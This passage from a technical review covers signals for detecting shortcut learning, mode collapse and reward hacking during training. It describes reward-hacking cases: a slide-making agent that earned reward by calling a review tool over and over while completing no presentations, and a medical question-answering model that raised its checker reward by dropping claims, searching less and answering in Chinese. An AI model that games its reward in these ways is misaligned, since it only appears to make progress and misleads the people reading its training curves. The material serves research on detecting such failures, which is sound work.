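Two medical datasets had a less obvious cue. In the first, the X-rays of Covid-19 patients came from one source and the rest came from another. In the second, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one hospital dataset and 90% of the healthy images came from another. In both, a network can predict the label by recognising the source. The histograms had a very high peak in the first four layers of a 121-layer network, although both diagnoses are difficult for people. Murali and colleagues then used Grad-CAM, which highlights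 the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. At layer 4, it highlighted areas outside the lungs.

In the most realistic test, a network learned to detect a collapsed lung in X-rays from a single dataset. Doctors treat this condition with a chest drain, so a drain, like the pacemaker wires, can reveal the diagnosis. After one epoch, the depth histogram had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The peaks at layers 4 and 40 hardly changed afterwards, while the one at layer 88 grew as the network learned harder images. Grad-CAM showed that the early layers responded to chest drains and irrelevant marks. The finished network distinguished patients with a drain from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.94. For patients without a drain, compared with the same healthy people, the AUROC was 0.74. The network's overall accuracy and AUROC curves did not show this difference.

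Votes in a partly trained network can be almost evenly split, so Murali and colleagues add a rule that an image's depth is undefined if the share of neighbours from one class is between 0.4 and 0.6 in any of the last three layers. Difficult images therefore tend to be missing from the early histograms, and easy ones stand out. In all of these experiments, the suspicious peak was visible within two epochs.

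Early histograms could save compute by exposing a shortcut before a bad run finishes, but this is not evidence that a training history reveals more than a single checkpoint. The shallow peaks in the collapsed-lung network were still there at the end of training, so the last checkpoint would have revealed them too.

An experiment with images of cows and birds gives some evidence that the peaks reflect the shortcut. In the training images, 90% of the cows were on grass and 90% of the birds were on water. The network reached 97.2% accuracy in training but 59.9% on test images with the backgrounds swapped, and its histogram peaked at layer 1. When Murali and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the training data, the histogram shifted towards later layers and test accuracy rose to 80.2%.

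### Depth and usable information

Murali and colleagues connect depth to usable information, which measures how much a particular kind of network can learn about the label from the input. Ordinary mutual information assumes unlimited computing power, so encrypting an image would not change it, although the network could no longer classify the image. For one example with input x and label y,

usable information = log₂ g′(y given x) − log₂ g(y)

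Here g′ is the probability that a network assigns to the label when it receives the input, and g is the probability assigned by a network that receives a blank. With two equally common classes, the input provides 0.99 bits of usable information if the first network gives the label a probability of 0.99, and 0.26 bits if it gives the label a probability of 0.6.

They prove that, under several assumptions about the network and how information builds up between layers, a dataset with sufficiently smaller depths than another has at least as much usable information. The measurements are consistent with this. When every ill patient had a chest drain, the average depth was 53.4 and the remaining uncertainty about the label was 0.117, compared with 75.3 and 0.232 when none did. For the Japanese characters, the remaining uncertainty was 0.002 with the patch and 0.059 without it.

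This explains why a network prefers the cue, but it also shows a weakness in using depth to detect shortcuts. Plentiful usable information means the label is easy for the network to predict, which is equally true of a simple task that has no shortcut.

### When the important words stop changing

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, applies a different kind of history to language models that classify text. After each epoch, the method estimates how much each token (a word or part of a word) influences the prediction. It multiplies the token's numerical representation by the gradient, takes the absolute value, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It then calculates

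drift = average of (1 − rank correlation between a text's token influences in this epoch and the previous one)

The Reasoning Stabilization Point is the first epoch at which the average drift over that epoch and the next is no greater than the median drift for the whole run.

Dhayalkar trained two small language models for five epochs on two tasks, judging whether a film review is positive and whether a sentence answers a question. Each setting had three runs. In a second experiment, 80% of the training texts began with a special token that indicated the label, while the validation texts had no such token. The stabilization point was epoch 3 in every run, with or without the planted shortcut.

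The definition almost guarantees this result. Five epochs give four drift values, D₂ to D₅. If drift falls steadily, the median is the average of D₃ and D₄. The average of D₂ and D₃ is above this median, and the average of D₃ and D₄ equals it, so the stabilization point must be epoch 3. In this design, the stabilization point carries no information about whether a shortcut is present.

A separate measurement, the share of total influence that fell on the planted token, did reveal the shortcut. This share peaked near epoch 3, while accuracy on clean validation texts remained fairly high. Peak accuracy was 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points lower than without the planted tokens, a drop an engineer might not notice without the clean run for comparison. But the measurement requires knowing which token was planted.

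### Testing a reward model with superficial edits

Reward models can also learn shortcuts, such as preferring longer or better formatted responses. A language model trained on their rewards could then learn to exploit these shortcuts. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tests for such shortcuts while the reward model trains.

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. Let m be the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the other. Before training, DynaCF makes several edited copies of the preferred response that should be equally good. Fixed rules remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition, or replace confident phrases with neutral ones. For mathematics and code, the edits must leave every number in place. During training, the current reward model scores the copies, and

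sensitivity = average change in m + penalty × share of copies for which m becomes negative

weight of the pair in training = 1 − sensitivity, but at least 0.1

Suppose m is 0.5 for the original pair, and 0.4 and −0.1 for two edited copies. The changes are 0.1 and 0.6, which average 0.35, and one of the two copies reverses the preference. With a penalty of 0.5, the sensitivity is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, and the pair gets a weight of 0.40.

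Under the formula, doubling all the model's scores would leave its preferences unchanged but raise the sensitivity to 0.95 and lower the weight to 0.1. An increase in sensitivity during training may therefore mean only that the scores have grown.

Liu and colleagues trained reward models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters and tested them on RM-Bench, a set of comparisons between better and worse responses. On the hard comparisons, where superficial cues are least reliable, DynaCF raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one. Without DynaCF, the smaller model scored the worse response higher in most of the hard comparisons, and with DynaCF its accuracy was at chance.

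The timing of the measurement made a large difference. The table gives the smaller model's overall accuracy on RM-Bench.

| When DynaCF measured sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 69.0% |
| Once, before training | 66.4% |
| Once, after the first 5% of training | 67.7% |
| Repeatedly, at the longest interval tested | 70.6% |
| Repeatedly, at the shortest interval tested | 72.6% |
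| Throughout training (full method) | 73.1% |

Out-of-date measurements did more harm than good. Liu and colleagues explain that before training, the model has not yet formed the preferences that create the shortcut. This is good evidence for testing during training, but DynaCF uses only the current model's scores at each step and doesn't analyse their history. It is also meant to improve the reward model, and its results don't include how often high sensitivity correctly identified a shortcut.

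### A shortcut or just an easy task?

Murali and colleagues use the same handwritten digits both as a misleading cue and as the intended feature, and the average prediction depth is 2.2 in both cases. That value is no cause for concern when the task is to recognise digits, but it is a warning sign when the task is to recognise clothing. A histogram of prediction depths is therefore evidence of a shortcut only if someone already knows that the task should be difficult.

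Murali and colleagues also found that depth is not essential to their approach. They replaced it with the uncertainty of a group of linear models trained on the same images. This ranked the datasets in nearly the same order of difficulty, with the white-patch characters again the easiest. Both methods seem to measure how easy a dataset is, and linear models can do that without any record of the larger network's training.

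Differences in learning speed between groups are also ambiguous evidence of a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* argues that a bias towards easy examples can harm a more difficult group even when the data are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut. In *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, Gu and Shi (2025) added a coloured patch to some classes and found that most networks already trained on other classes reached moderate accuracy sooner than networks trained from scratch. But covering the patch improved the previously trained networks' accuracy, so they were not using it as a shortcut.

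*Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) compared confidence histories for different types of altered digit. The histories differed by type even though the finished models had similar AUROCs, but the comparison required knowing the type of each image. The other methods need outside information too:

| Method | Possible sign of a shortcut | Innocent explanation | Information needed to decide |
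|---|---|---|---|
| SPARE | Early outputs for one class form separate clusters | One group is harder to learn | A person's judgement of what each cluster has in common |
| Prediction depth | Many predictions settle in the first layers | The task is simple | The expected difficulty, a look at the highlighted image areas, or a dataset with the cue balanced |
| Token influence | A few tokens account for much of the prediction | Those tokens are real evidence, such as "terrible" in a film review | Which tokens are irrelevant to the task |
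| DynaCF | Superficial edits change the preference | An edit removed something useful | Edited responses that are known to be equally good |

None of these studies measured how often its method raises a false alarm on ordinary easy tasks. The outside information may also contain errors. The collapsed-lung dataset did not record which patients had chest drains, so Murali and colleagues trained another network to find them, using labels extracted from the written reports in a different dataset. Any drains that network missed would have put patients in the wrong group for the comparison between AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.74.

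## Which training signals reveal mode collapse?

Most of the signals described so far are measured on single examples, such as the loss on one photograph or the prediction depth of one X-ray. They cannot show mode collapse, because each output of a collapsed model may be good on its own. Researchers have instead looked for mode collapse in the loss of the whole run, the weights, and how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Much of the early work was on image generators.

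### Image generators whose loss ignores variety

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives real and generated images and gives each one a probability D of being real. In the original design, the discriminator learns to raise the following value and the generator learns to lower it:

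average of ln D(real image) + average of ln(1 − D(generated image))

Only the second average depends on the generator, and each term in it is calculated from one image. Suppose one generator makes images of a thousand different dogs and another makes a thousand images of the same dog. If the discriminator gives every image a probability of 0.5, both generators have the same loss of ln 0.5, or about −0.69.

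The generator's loss also depends on the discriminator, so a generator that stays the same gets a worse loss when the discriminator improves. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained a large GAN called BigGAN on photographs. The discriminator's loss approached zero during training and jumped only when the run collapsed. The discriminator's accuracy was above 98% on the training photographs but 50% to 55% on new ones, no better than guessing, so its low loss did not mean that it had learned what real photographs look like.

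Scores for image quality can improve as variety disappears. Restricting BigGAN's random inputs to values near zero makes individual images better but more alike. When this was done, the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognises images with confidence, rose from about 99 to 206. A second measure, which compares the whole set of generated images with real ones and also penalises lost variety, worsened from 8.7 to 25 (lower is better).

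A more direct check is to count what the generator makes. Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2018), in *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, do this in three steps:

1. Train the GAN on a dataset with equal numbers of images from several classes, without giving it the class labels.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on the same dataset.
3. Generate a large set of images, classify them, and compare the number in each class.

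All five GAN designs tested on photographs of faces and scenes produced images of some classes more often than others. The measured imbalance depended on how finely the classifier divided the images. With three classes of scene, the generated images were fairly balanced, but with five, some classes almost vanished.

Santurkar and colleagues also repeated the count during training and found that the imbalance did not shrink. In two designs the dominant class kept changing, while in another the same classes dominated throughout. Because the dominant class can change, engineers need to calculate the imbalance at each checkpoint before averaging. If a generator makes 90% bedrooms at one checkpoint and 90% kitchens at the next, averaging the two counts gives an even split, even though the generator had collapsed both times.

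Counting the images in each class doesn't detect a loss of variety within a class. A generator that repeated one bedroom image and one kitchen image equally often would pass. To test for variety within classes, Santurkar and colleagues trained a separate generator on each of two classes, trained a classifier on the generated images, and tested it on real ones. The classifier did about as well as one trained on a hundredth of the real data or less.

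### Curvature and growing weights

Checks like these require generating and classifying many images, so an alarm based on the weights alone would be convenient. *Combating Mode Collapse in GAN training* (Durall, Chatzimichailidis and colleagues, 2020) examines the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights vary. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, give the curvature in the most sharply curved directions. For a network with a million weights, the Hessian would have a trillion entries, so Durall and colleagues estimate the eigenvalues without storing it, by multiplying it by one vector at a time.

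One paper trained GANs on four datasets of small images, such as handwritten digits and clothing. The generator's largest eigenvalues began to rise at about epoch 25, around the time the images started to lose variety, so they gave little or no advance warning of the collapse. The paper's correlations of 0.72 to 0.90 are between the generator's eigenvalues and the discriminator's, so they do not measure how well either predicts a collapse.

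An intervention by Durall and colleagues gives better evidence that curvature contributes to mode collapse. They removed the component of each gradient that pointed along the most sharply curved directions. The GAN trained on digits then kept producing varied images, and its average Inception Score rose from 4.30 to 7.14. Scores also rose on the other datasets, but one of these results must contain an error, because its average (8.53) is higher than its maximum (7.67).

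In BigGAN, "collapse" means a sudden fall in image quality over a few hundred training steps, not a measured loss of variety. Brock and colleagues searched many statistics for an early sign of it and found the largest singular values of the weight matrices most useful. A matrix's largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it can stretch its input. In a few of the generator's layers, these values grew throughout training and shot up at the collapse, but there was "no consistent threshold at which collapse occurs".

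A signal that grows throughout training is hard to use as an alarm because the step count grows too. In one BigGAN configuration, eight runs collapsed after an average of 165,000 steps, with a spread of only 13,000. With a narrower network, the average was 371,000 steps and the spread was 7,000. Someone repeating a known configuration could therefore forecast the collapse fairly well by counting steps, so singular values would be worth monitoring only if they improved on that forecast.

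Detecting collapse early helps only if there is a useful way to respond. Brock and colleagues found that limiting the singular values stopped their growth but did not prevent collapse. A strong penalty on the discriminator's gradients did prevent it, but lowered the Inception Score by 45%. When they restarted runs from checkpoints 10,000 or 20,000 steps before the collapse, lowering the generator's learning rate sometimes delayed it by more than 100,000 steps, but the images stopped improving. They eventually let runs collapse and used earlier checkpoints.

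### Policy entropy

A language model gives an explicit probability to every possible next token, which a GAN does not do for its images. In reinforcement learning, engineers can therefore measure directly how widely the model, or policy, spreads its probability. If pₖ is the probability of option k, then

policy entropy: H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose a model chooses between four answers and gives each a probability of 0.25. Its entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If the probabilities change to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.17 nats. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same whether the favoured answer is right or wrong.

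In practice, researchers average the entropy over the tokens of many responses, but this average can be a poor guide to how varied the answers are. If the first token of a 100-token response determines which of four equally likely answers the model gives, and the other 99 tokens follow with certainty, the average entropy is only 1.39 / 100, or 0.014 nats. If the model instead always reaches the same answer but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at every token, the average entropy is 0.69 nats, fifty times as high.

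### How rewarded answers crowd out the rest

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, derive what one update does to the raw scores behind the probabilities. If A is the advantage, the changes are roughly proportional to

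sampled token: A × (1 − its probability)

every other token: −A × its probability

This example treats each of four answers as a single token and applies one update with an advantage and step size of 1.

| Update | Probabilities afterwards | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 |
| The model samples the first answer | 0.78, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.78 |
| The model samples the second answer | 0.45, 0.32, 0.12, 0.12 | 1.23 |

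Rewarding the favourite lowers the entropy, and rewarding a rare answer raises it. But the model samples the favourite seven times as often as the second answer, so training has far more opportunities to reinforce it. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for predicting the effect. Reinforcing a token with probability p usually lowers the entropy, H, if −ln p is less than H, and raises it if −ln p is greater. In the example, H is 0.94, and −ln p is 0.36 for the favourite and 2.30 for the others. The effects reverse when the advantage is negative.

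Jin and colleagues tested the role of rewarded tokens by leaving some tokens out of training. Ordinary GRPO gave an entropy of 0.018 nats. Training without negative-advantage tokens gave 0.015 nats, while training without positive-advantage tokens gave 0.884 nats.

The process reinforces itself because, as the favourite approaches a probability of 1, the model hardly ever tries the alternatives and has little chance of discovering that one of them would earn more. When every response in a group is the same and gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Chen and colleagues also cite a result by Shen that, when nothing controls the entropy, the size of the training gradient is at most twice the entropy. This limit is 2.77 at an entropy of 1.39 but only 0.34 at an entropy of 0.17, so a collapsed model also learns more slowly.

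### Does better performance use up entropy?

If training converts entropy into performance, an engineer could read the remaining potential of a run from its entropy. Cui and colleagues (2025) fitted a relation of this kind, which Chen and colleagues give as

R = −a exp(H) + b

where R is performance and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With a positive a, performance rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a when the entropy reaches zero. Two early measurements are enough to calculate both constants. Suppose accuracy is 0.30 when the entropy is 1.39 and 0.50 when it is 0.69. Then a is 0.1, b is 0.7 and the ceiling is 0.60. By the time the entropy has fallen to 0.17, the predicted accuracy is 0.58, and further training can add almost nothing.

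Jin and colleagues found that performance can improve without a lasting loss of entropy. They trained a mathematical language model with 7 billion parameters on about 17,000 problems. In some runs, they added a bonus for entropy whenever it fell below its value before training, and kept increasing the bonus while entropy stayed too low. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around its starting value. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks reached 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO, whose entropy had collapsed. Cui and colleagues' formula may still describe runs in which nobody controls the entropy.

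The formula also implies that performance always rises as entropy falls, which would give a rank correlation of −1. Jin and colleagues measured −0.89 on a coding benchmark, +0.63 on an instruction-following test, and between −0.15 and +0.42 on the five mathematics benchmarks. On most of these tasks, an engineer could not have told from entropy alone whether accuracy was rising or falling.

Entropy was a better guide to how diverse the responses were and how informative the model's confidence was, both of which declined as entropy fell. Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. An entropy penalty increased this narrowing, and an entropy bonus reduced it.

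### Entropy compared with success over many attempts

Another way to measure narrowing is to sample many responses to each problem. Jin and colleagues use Avg@64, the average share of 64 attempts that are correct, and Pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of the 64 is correct.

Avg@64 and Pass@64 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each independent attempt. Its Avg@64 is 5%, but its Pass@64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If training then makes it always solve half of the problems and never solve the rest, both scores become 50%. Avg@64 has risen tenfold even though the number of problems the model can solve within 64 attempts has fallen by nearly half.

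The table gives some of the results, with the scores in per cent. "Other tasks" are the coding and instruction-following benchmarks.

| Training method | Entropy | Avg@64, maths | Pass@64, maths | Pass@64, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 55.3 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 53.2 |
| GRPO, two updates | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 | 52.8 |
| GRPO, four updates | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 52.5 |
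| GRPO with larger decreases in probability | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 | 49.5 |
| No negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 52.5 |
| Entropy held near its starting value | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 51.1 |
| No positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 44.3 |

With more updates per batch, Avg@64 rose slightly while entropy and Pass@64 fell, which is the pattern engineers worry about. But the size of the fall in entropy was a poor predictor of the fall in Pass@64. Going from one update to two cut entropy by 0.095 nats and Pass@64 by 1.2 percentage points, while going from two to four cut entropy by only 0.005 nats but Pass@64 by 2.0 points. Conversely, Pass@64 was almost the same at entropies of 0.118 and 0.884.

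Of the 19 trained versions that Jin and colleagues compare, two solved fewer mathematics problems within 64 attempts than the model did before training. These two also had the lowest entropies, so entropy separates them from the other 17 with an AUROC of 1. However, the threshold would have to lie between 0.0158, the higher of the two failures' entropies, and 0.0167, the entropy of a version with a Pass@64 of 71%. A gap this narrow, based on two failures and one starting model, is unlikely to give a usable cut-off for another model.

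Entropy did not predict the drop in Pass@64 outside mathematics. All 19 versions had a lower Pass@64 than the untrained model on non-mathematical tasks, and the version with the highest entropy lost the most.

Pass@64 can also miss a loss of variety, because a model that always gives the same correct solution scores 100%, as does one that finds many. Counting distinct answers ignores correctness, so 64 different wrong answers would count as perfect variety. The two measures are most useful together. If a model gives few distinct answers and its Pass@64 is falling from one checkpoint to the next, it has narrowed in a way that loses correct solutions.

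Direct measures also require a lot of extra sampling. Testing a checkpoint with 64 attempts at each of 500 problems takes 32,000 responses, whereas engineers can calculate entropy from the responses that training already produces. A reasonable compromise is to record entropy continuously and sample many answers when it drops quickly.

### When to roll back

Falling entropy can be a sign of healthy learning, so an automatic alarm shouldn't rely on it alone. One option is to compare the entropy with a schedule. Chen and colleagues set a lower limit at 20% of the starting entropy and an upper limit that falls steadily from the starting value to the lower limit. When the entropy leaves this band, the algorithm changes how much each update may raise or lower token probabilities. For a run that starts at 0.5 nats, the band would be 0.1 to 0.5 at the beginning and 0.1 to 0.3 halfway through. The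 schedule allows for a normal decline but doesn't measure whether the model is still improving.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, check both. They trained an agent that answers questions by searching the web and inspecting images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. Their rule takes moving averages of the entropy H and the outcome score a (how correct the final answers are) over w updates. It detects a collapse when

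H (w updates ago) − H (now) ≥ a set amount

|a (now) − a (w updates ago)| ≤ a small tolerance

and both conditions hold for several checks in a row. Suppose the set amount is 0.05 and the tolerance is 0.01. If the entropy falls from 0.30 to 0.20 while the outcome score goes from 0.400 to 0.405, the conditions hold. If the score rises to 0.480 instead, they don't, because the agent is still learning. When the rule detects a collapse, training returns to the last checkpoint before it, with a stronger bonus for entropy and a lower learning rate.

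Tang and colleagues used the outcome score instead of the full training reward, which also includes bonuses and penalties for the agent's behaviour. The full reward could rise because the agent repeated fewer searches, even if its answers were no better.

The evidence for the rule comes from one run, which Tang and colleagues resumed from step 20 and trained to step 25. Its entropy eventually recovered, and it scored higher on validation questions than the original continuation did. They changed the entropy bonus and the learning rate together, so it is unclear which change helped. Scores also depend on the number of tool rounds allowed. The resumed agent scored 42.3% with 75 rounds in this validation, while the paper's main benchmark comparison, which allows 50, gives 35.7%.

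A single rescue is not enough to estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The GAN studies do not provide these rates either, since Brock and colleagues found no consistent threshold and Durall and colleagues did not test one. False alarms seem likely at least when an agent has learned everything it can from its training questions. Such an agent will also stop improving and become more certain, so it would meet Tang and colleagues' two conditions even though nothing had gone wrong.

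### A rising reward and a single tool

A rule of this kind can fail to detect a collapse, as the slide-making agent in *Learning to Present* shows. The agent had 14 tools for researching, writing and editing slides. Calling its review tool earned a guaranteed bonus of only 0.01, but more productive tools could fail and bring a penalty. The table compares the training reward with tests of saved checkpoints on 48 presentation tasks.

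| Steps | Average reward | Lowest and highest | Presentations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.953 | −1.188, −0.750 | – |
| 150–199 | −0.655 | −1.063, −0.250 | 95.8% at step 200 |
| 250–299 | −0.375 | −0.750, −0.063 | 0% at step 300 |
| 350–399 | −0.125 | −0.375, 0.000 | – |
| 500 and later | −0.08 to −0.13 | −0.375, 0.000 | 0% at step 1,000 |

The reward kept rising for at least 100 steps after the agent had stopped completing presentations. If applied to this reward, Tang and colleagues' rule would have classified the narrowing as healthy learning until the reward levelled off. Applying the rule to the quality of the finished slides might not have helped either, because its second condition requires the outcome to stay almost constant, and the quality score fell from 0.724 to zero between steps 200 and 300. The rule would need another condition for outcomes that get worse.

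The training loss was no more informative. GRPO compares each response with its group's average, so the advantages average zero whether the whole group is good or bad. The loss fluctuated within a narrow band throughout the run.

The spread of rewards also did not show how varied the agent's behaviour was. The high variance at step 300 at first seemed to be evidence of healthy diversity, but testing the checkpoint showed that it came from leftover habits of the original model. The highest rewards, which were zero, came from successful calls to the review tool, which changed nothing, and not from new slides.

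Counting the calls to each tool would have shown the narrowing of the agent's behaviour more clearly, though not its cause. At step 300, the agent took two productive actions and then called the review tool on its remaining 33 turns. If the two actions used different tools, the entropy of its tool choices was 0.26 nats, compared with a maximum of 2.64 for 14 tools used equally often. At step 1,000, it called the review tool on all 35 turns, and the entropy was zero.

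## Do the usual training curves warn of reward hacking?

The slide-making agent's reward kept rising after its presentations had failed, so the run looked successful from the reward curve alone. Engineers also record other curves during reinforcement learning, such as response length and the model's distance from its starting point. These could serve as warnings if they changed recognisably when the proxy reward and the gold reward began to diverge.

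### How the gold reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured both rewards by using a large reward model in place of human judges. Its preferences provided the training data for smaller reward models, which were the proxies. They then trained language models on the proxies and scored the responses with the large model. In reinforcement learning, the gold reward, counted from the starting model's score, roughly followed

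gold reward = d(a − b ln d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data, and d is the square root of the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the current model and the starting model. If p(y) is the current model's probability of giving response y, and q(y) is the starting model's, then

KL divergence = Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y)), summed over all responses

The KL divergence is zero when the starting model and the current model give every response the same probability. If the starting model gave a response one time in ten and the current model always gives it, the KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Engineers can't sum over every possible response, so they sample responses from the current model and average the logarithm of the ratio of the current model's probability to the starting model's.

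The gold reward peaks where its slope, a − b − b ln d, is zero, which gives d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5 = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

Engineers can measure the KL divergence at any step, but they need gold scores to fit a and b. The peak is also very sensitive to these constants. If b were 0.35 instead of 0.4, the gold reward would peak at 41 nats, twice as far from the starting model. At 4 nats, the gold rewards for these two values of b would be 1.51 and 1.45, so even fairly accurate early gold scores would leave the position of the peak uncertain.

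A small test set makes this worse. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a ranking based on 36 test samples that changed when the test grew to 500. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and 2 with 500, so the smaller test could easily miss the start of a decline.

### What the usual curves record

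Each common curve responds to what the training algorithm reinforces, whether or not the reinforced behaviour is what the engineers wanted.

| Curve | Possible change during a hack | Healthy change that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Rises, then levels off | The model masters the task |
| Reward spread within a group | Rises while some responses use the exploit, then falls | Some responses solve the task, then all of them do |
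| KL divergence | Rises | The model learns a new way of working |
| Policy entropy | Falls as one exploit takes over | The model becomes more certain of right answers |
| Gradient size | Rises as the exploit spreads, then falls | A correct method spreads in the same way |
| Response length | Rises or falls, depending on the exploit | Reasoning gets longer, or solutions get more concise |

In a group of eight responses that each score 0 or 1, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.43 if two score 1, 0.5 if four do, and zero if all eight do. These values are the same whether the responses solve the problem or exploit a faulty test.

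Filtering the groups can also hide the change. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training large models for coding and other tasks, describes a filter that discards groups whose responses all pass or all fail. With pass-or-fail rewards, the spread in the remaining groups can never reach zero. To see an exploit take over completely, engineers have to record the spread before filtering.

Response length is also hard to interpret. In the experiments below, one set of models gamed its judges with longer responses, while another model got higher rewards for very short ones. Xiaomi rewards concise solutions, so shorter responses in its runs may mean training is working as intended.

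Verma uses the curves mainly to decide what to inspect next. If entropy collapses and then explodes, the book recommends also checking the reward spread and response length. If the reward rises while test results fall, it recommends checking each reward component separately and auditing the model's behaviour. This second pattern is much better evidence of hacking than a reward curve alone, but only because the test results measure quality independently. The advice comes from Verma's own runs on one or a few GPUs, and such experience doesn't give a detection rate or a typical lead time.

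### The order of changes in a medical run

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, recorded several curves while a model learned to exploit its reward. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to answer medical questions by searching a library of medical texts. A separate checker split each answer into claims and labelled each claim as supported by the retrieved text, contradicted by it, or neutral. The reward was

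reward = base × (1 + φ) + format penalty

φ = average over the claims of (value of the label × the checker's confidence)

A supported claim scores 1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1.5, and φ stays between −1 and 1. The base combines a score for how well the answer matches a reference answer with a score for its length. The format penalty, which Ji and colleagues added later, lowers the reward when answer tags are missing or the answer is very short.

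Suppose two answers have the same base reward. The first makes four claims, two supported with a confidence of 0.9 and two neutral, so φ is 0.45. The second makes one claim, also supported with a confidence of 0.9, so φ is 0.9. The checker multiplies the first answer's reward by 1.45 and the second's by 1.9, so the model can get a higher reward by leaving out any claim the checker might not support.

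The base did little to prevent this. Its length score reached the maximum at only 80 characters. On new questions, the finished model's answers had an average word overlap of 0.18 with the reference answers. With that overlap and no exact match, the length score would make up almost four-fifths of the base.

With GPT-4o-mini as the checker and no safeguards, the curves changed in this order:

1. The checker's reward levelled off near step 50.
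2. Answers became much shorter near step 60.
3. The model began to search less near step 110.
4. Text in languages other than English became more common near step 140.

Ji and colleagues also trained a model with a weaker signal from a small classifier that supported fewer claims. This model's checker reward stayed lower, and none of the four changes occurred.

The reward levelled off about 10 steps before the answers shortened and about 90 steps before the language changed. But reward also levels off when a model has learned its task, so the plateau alone could not show that the model was hacking. The shorter answers were more informative because an engineer could read them and see what was missing, but the hack had already begun by the time they appeared.

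The order of the changes may not carry over to other runs. Ji and colleagues used one random seed for each set-up. Their main account also describes a different process, in which their own fixes partly determined the order, because each new shortcut appeared after they had blocked the previous one. The average answer first shrank from 394 to 130 characters. A penalty on very short answers raised this to 216, but then 98% of answers used no search. A bonus for searching brought searches back and cut the average length to 141. When they limited the number of turns, 64.4% of the answers were in Chinese, until they told the model to respond in English.

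Ji and colleagues argue that a strong checker signal causes the hacking. The share of supported claims was 86.1% with GPT-4o-mini and 54.0% with the classifier. However, a smaller model trained with the same classifier had 85.3% of its claims supported and did not go through the same sequence, so an alarm set at 75% would have flagged that run too. Another table in the paper gives 80.1% for what appears to be the same set-up as the 54.0%, so the difference between the two signals is less certain.

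The two runs produced finished answers that were almost equally similar to the reference answers. Average similarity was 0.591 for the run with the strong signal and 0.600 for the run with the weaker signal, a difference that Ji and colleagues say may be noise. The untrained model scored 0.538.

A checker can also fail by giving almost every claim the same label. One of the four checkers labelled more than 97% of claims neutral, which kept φ close to zero and gave the model almost nothing to learn from. Ji and colleagues recommend tracking the checker's labels on the model's own answers during training, because accuracy on a separate test set did not reveal either problem.

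### Why a small exploit may barely move KL

KL divergence measures how improbable the new behaviour was under the starting model, not how much harm it does. Suppose a judge gives extra credit for a polite closing phrase, and 10% of the starting model's responses already contain one. The model can include the phrase in every response at a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats, well below the peak of 20 nats in the earlier example. For a 500-token response, that averages less than 0.005 nats per token.

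In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues make this objection to KL as a detector and add that models can over-optimise a reward even under a strict KL limit. Ji and colleagues likewise argue that a KL penalty restricts the size of a change but not its direction.

One reply is to measure how the reward model represents the responses, since an exploit has to affect the reward model in order to work. The Cluster Separation Index does this. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *InfoRM*, a method that trains a reward model to keep only the information it needs to predict people's preferences. The index takes four steps:

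1. Pass responses from the starting model and the current model through the reward model, and save its compressed representation of each one as a point.
2. Group the current model's points into clusters.
3. Measure the distance from the centre of each cluster to the nearest point from the starting model.
4. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and add up the results.

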